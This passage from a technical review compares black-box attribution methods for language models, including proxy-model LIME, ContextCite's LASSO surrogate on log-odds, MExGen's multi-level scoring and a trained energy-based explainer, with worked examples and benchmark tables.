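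This check is least useful for explaining mistakes, which users investigating a closed model often want to do. When a hosted model answered wrongly and Qwen answered correctly, they picked the same sentence only 40% to 49% of the time, even within the top third.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*. They used LIME and KernelSHAP explanations generated with cheap models to explain expensive ones such as GPT-4o. Before using a cheap model as a proxy for a task, they tested on up to 50 examples whether its explanations reached at least 90% of the fidelity of the expensive model's own. They then used the proxy only for prompts on which both models gave the same answer. The proxies that passed kept more than 90% of the fidelity and reduced the cost of explaining GPT-4o by 90.5% on average.

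These results are compatible with the low agreement on attributions, because fidelity here is the share of edited prompts for which the linear surrogate correctly predicts the target model's output. On MMLU, a LIME surrogate fitted to GPT-4o predicted 88.0% of GPT-4o's outputs, and one fitted to Qwen2.5-7B predicted 80.8% of them, or 92% as many. If GPT-4o kept its original answer on 80% of the edited prompts, a surrogate that always predicted that answer would score 80% without ranking any words. The surrogate fitted to Qwen2.5-7B would beat that baseline by 0.8 percentage points, and the one fitted to GPT-4o by 8.

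A practical test better shows how useful a proxy's explanation is. Liu and colleagues scored whole solved examples, rather than words, and removed the least important ones from GPT-4o's prompts while keeping at least 90% of its accuracy. Averaged over eight tasks, the proxies' scores allowed 91% as much compression as GPT-4o's own. But removing examples at random also worked quite well, and the proxies' scores gave about 65% of the improvement over random removal that GPT-4o's scores gave. The proxies did better at finding deliberately harmful examples. On one sentiment task, removing the examples that the proxy scored as harmful raised accuracy to 94.0%, compared with 94.2% using GPT-4o's scores.

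### ContextCite's linear fit

ContextCite scores the fixed answer with the model that wrote it, so it needs no proxy. Its linear surrogate predicts the log-odds of the answer from the sentences that remain. If $p_i$ is the answer's probability under mask $z_i$, the regression minimises
$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\beta_0+\beta^{\top}z_i-\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|$$

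Using an answer's log-odds instead of its probability can make a non-additive response additive. Suppose an answer has log-odds of -2 without two relevant sentences, and each sentence adds 4. Its probability is 0.12 with neither sentence, 0.88 with one and 0.998 with both. Each sentence alone raises the probability by 0.76, so an additive model of the probabilities would predict 1.64 for both, which is impossible. An additive model of the log-odds is exact. Long answers have very low probabilities, so their log-odds are almost the same as their log-probabilities, and the choice between the two matters mainly for short answers.

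The last term of the formula is the LASSO penalty. In the example with 98 sentences and 32 masks, a regression without it could fit all the outputs exactly in infinitely many ways, and its R² would be 1 even if the outputs were random. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore test the surrogate on masks that were not used to fit it. In the same example, it predicted the answer's log-odds well on those masks.

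This is the best evidence that a linear surrogate can work on a language model, but whether it does depends on the text, and sentences that repeat each other are a common exception. Suppose the log-odds are 4 if either of two sentences is present and -2 if both are missing. Removing one sentence at a time would give both a score of zero. With equally weighted random masks and no penalty, the surrogate gives each sentence a coefficient of 3, and the sum matches the drop of 6 when both are missing. But the surrogate's R² is only 0.67, because it predicts a drop of 3 when just one is missing, and the actual drop is zero.

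Additive explanations are difficult to fit when a question combines facts from several sentences. In the SPEX tests, LIME fitted short HotpotQA texts poorly even with sentences as units. Larger units make additivity more plausible, but the fit still needs testing for each prompt.

Picov and Goru also tested RoPE-LIME on HotpotQA, comparing its results with the sentences that annotators had marked as supporting facts. Its mean AUROC ranged from 0.62 for texts of 9 to 11 sentences to 0.89 for those with two or three. Removing one sentence at a time gave 0.45 to 0.77. Some of RoPE-LIME's advantage comes from choosing the best sampling settings for each text length on the same examples used for the comparison. For the longest texts, of which there were only 24, the best settings gave 0.815 and the next best 0.683.

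Picov and Goru say the number of samples grows logarithmically with the number of sentences, following the formula $N=c\log K$. But for every length except the shortest, the best value of $c$ was the number of sentences itself, which makes the number of samples grow slightly faster than the number of sentences. The saving therefore comes mostly from replacing the closed model.

### From sentences to words

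*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a method that scores sentences first, splits the few highest-scoring ones into phrases or words, and then repeats the analysis on the smaller units and the remaining sentences. For a document with 40 sentences of 20 words each, removing each word in turn would take 800 model calls, while removing each sentence in turn takes 40. Splitting the top three sentences into words leaves 37 sentences and 60 words, so the second round takes 97 calls, for a total of 137.

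The shortcut can miss a sentence with two parts that have opposite effects. If one half raises the answer's log-probability by 2 and the other lowers it by 2, the sentence scores zero and MExGen never splits it.

MExGen can use several regression methods. C-LIME, its version of LIME, removes only a few units at a time and draws about five or ten masks per unit instead of thousands. Monteiro Paes and colleagues judged explanations by removing the highest-ranked units, up to 20% of the text, and measuring how far the output moved from the original. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better. Figures can be compared only within a row, because the measure of change differs between models.

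| Task | Model | C-LIME | One unit at a time | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (XSUM) | DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| News summaries (XSUM) | Llama 3 8B | 22.4 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | Llama 3 8B | 26.4 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| Questions (SQuAD) | Flan-T5-Large | 62.7 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| Questions (SQuAD) | Llama 3 8B | 56.4 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

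PartitionSHAP, an existing method that estimates Shapley values for spans of tokens, did better in only one of these cases. Removing one unit at a time worked almost as well as C-LIME, so the joint effects of units added little to the ranking on these tasks. C-LIME clearly outperformed ordinary LIME on DistilBART with the same units and number of model calls. This supports keeping the masks close to the original text, although the test favours such masks because it never removes more than a fifth of the text.

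Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compare fixed-answer scoring with measures that use only newly generated text. For DistilBART, rankings based on log-probability correlated at only 0.43 to 0.58 with those based on the text measures, which mostly agreed much better with each other. Explanations based on log-probability performed well even when judged by changes in newly generated text. The researchers recommend log-probabilities when a model provides them.

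In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, however, 57% thought that an explanation based on text similarity better described how the model had produced its summary, while 35% chose the one based on log-probability. The participants saw only highlighted texts, not how the model responded to edits, so their judgments are weak evidence of fidelity.

### An explainer trained in advance

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, train an explainer in advance. They collect a model's answers to many prompts and train a network to assign a low score, called an energy, to matching prompts and answers and a high one to mismatched pairs. A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences that match a given sentence of the answer, so that the remaining prompt sentences do not match it.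 Training takes about 20,000 calls to the language model, and later explanations take none. Their LIME baseline needed 1,000 calls per prompt, so the trained explainer uses fewer calls in total beyond 20 prompts.

The explainer was tested on short biographies that Llama 3.1 8B wrote from lists of facts. The model then wrote a new biography from only the selected facts, and another from only the remaining facts. A third model estimated how strongly each new text implied the original sentence, and the explanation's score is the difference between the two estimates.

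| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random selection | -0.244 |
| Trained explainer | 0.108 |
| One sentence at a time, fixed answer | 0.123 |
| LIME, newly generated answers | 0.131 |
| LIME, fixed answer | 0.149 |

The two LIME versions compare fixed and newly generated answers fairly directly, since both use sentences. The version with the fixed answer scores slightly higher, even though the score depends on newly generated text. But the score also depends on how many facts a method selects. If a random method selected half the facts, its expected score would be about zero. The random baseline probably scored well below zero because it selected few facts and left most of the useful ones unselected.

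The trained explainer did much worse on another measure, the log-likelihood of the original sentence. It scored 0.124, compared with 0.421 for LIME with newly generated answers and 0.725 for a simple search for matching words. Biographies tend to copy their facts, which helps the word search. The explainer learns mainly which prompts and answers occur together, not how the model responds when a sentence is missing, so Rezaee and colleagues describe their method as observational rather than causal.

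### What a sentence score leaves out

Larger units improve a linear fit partly by hiding interactions between the words within them. In the "not bad" example, treating the phrase as one unit leaves two cases, a score of 0.4 when it is present and 0 when it is absent, which a linear surrogate reproduces exactly. The interaction of 1.4 between the words remains, but the surrogate no longer has to represent it. This makes the explanation better for identifying which passage supports an answer, but the phrase's single score doesn't show whether "not" affected the model's output.

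Sentence removal is also poorly suited to short prompts. "What is the meaning of life?" is a single unit, so the only possible edit is to delete the whole prompt. Sentence scores also cannot explain why a typing error, a colon or "ANSWERS" in place of "Answers" changes an output, because the explainer never makes such edits. An analyst can still measure the effect of one of these changes directly, without a linear surrogate, by scoring the fixed answer before and after it.
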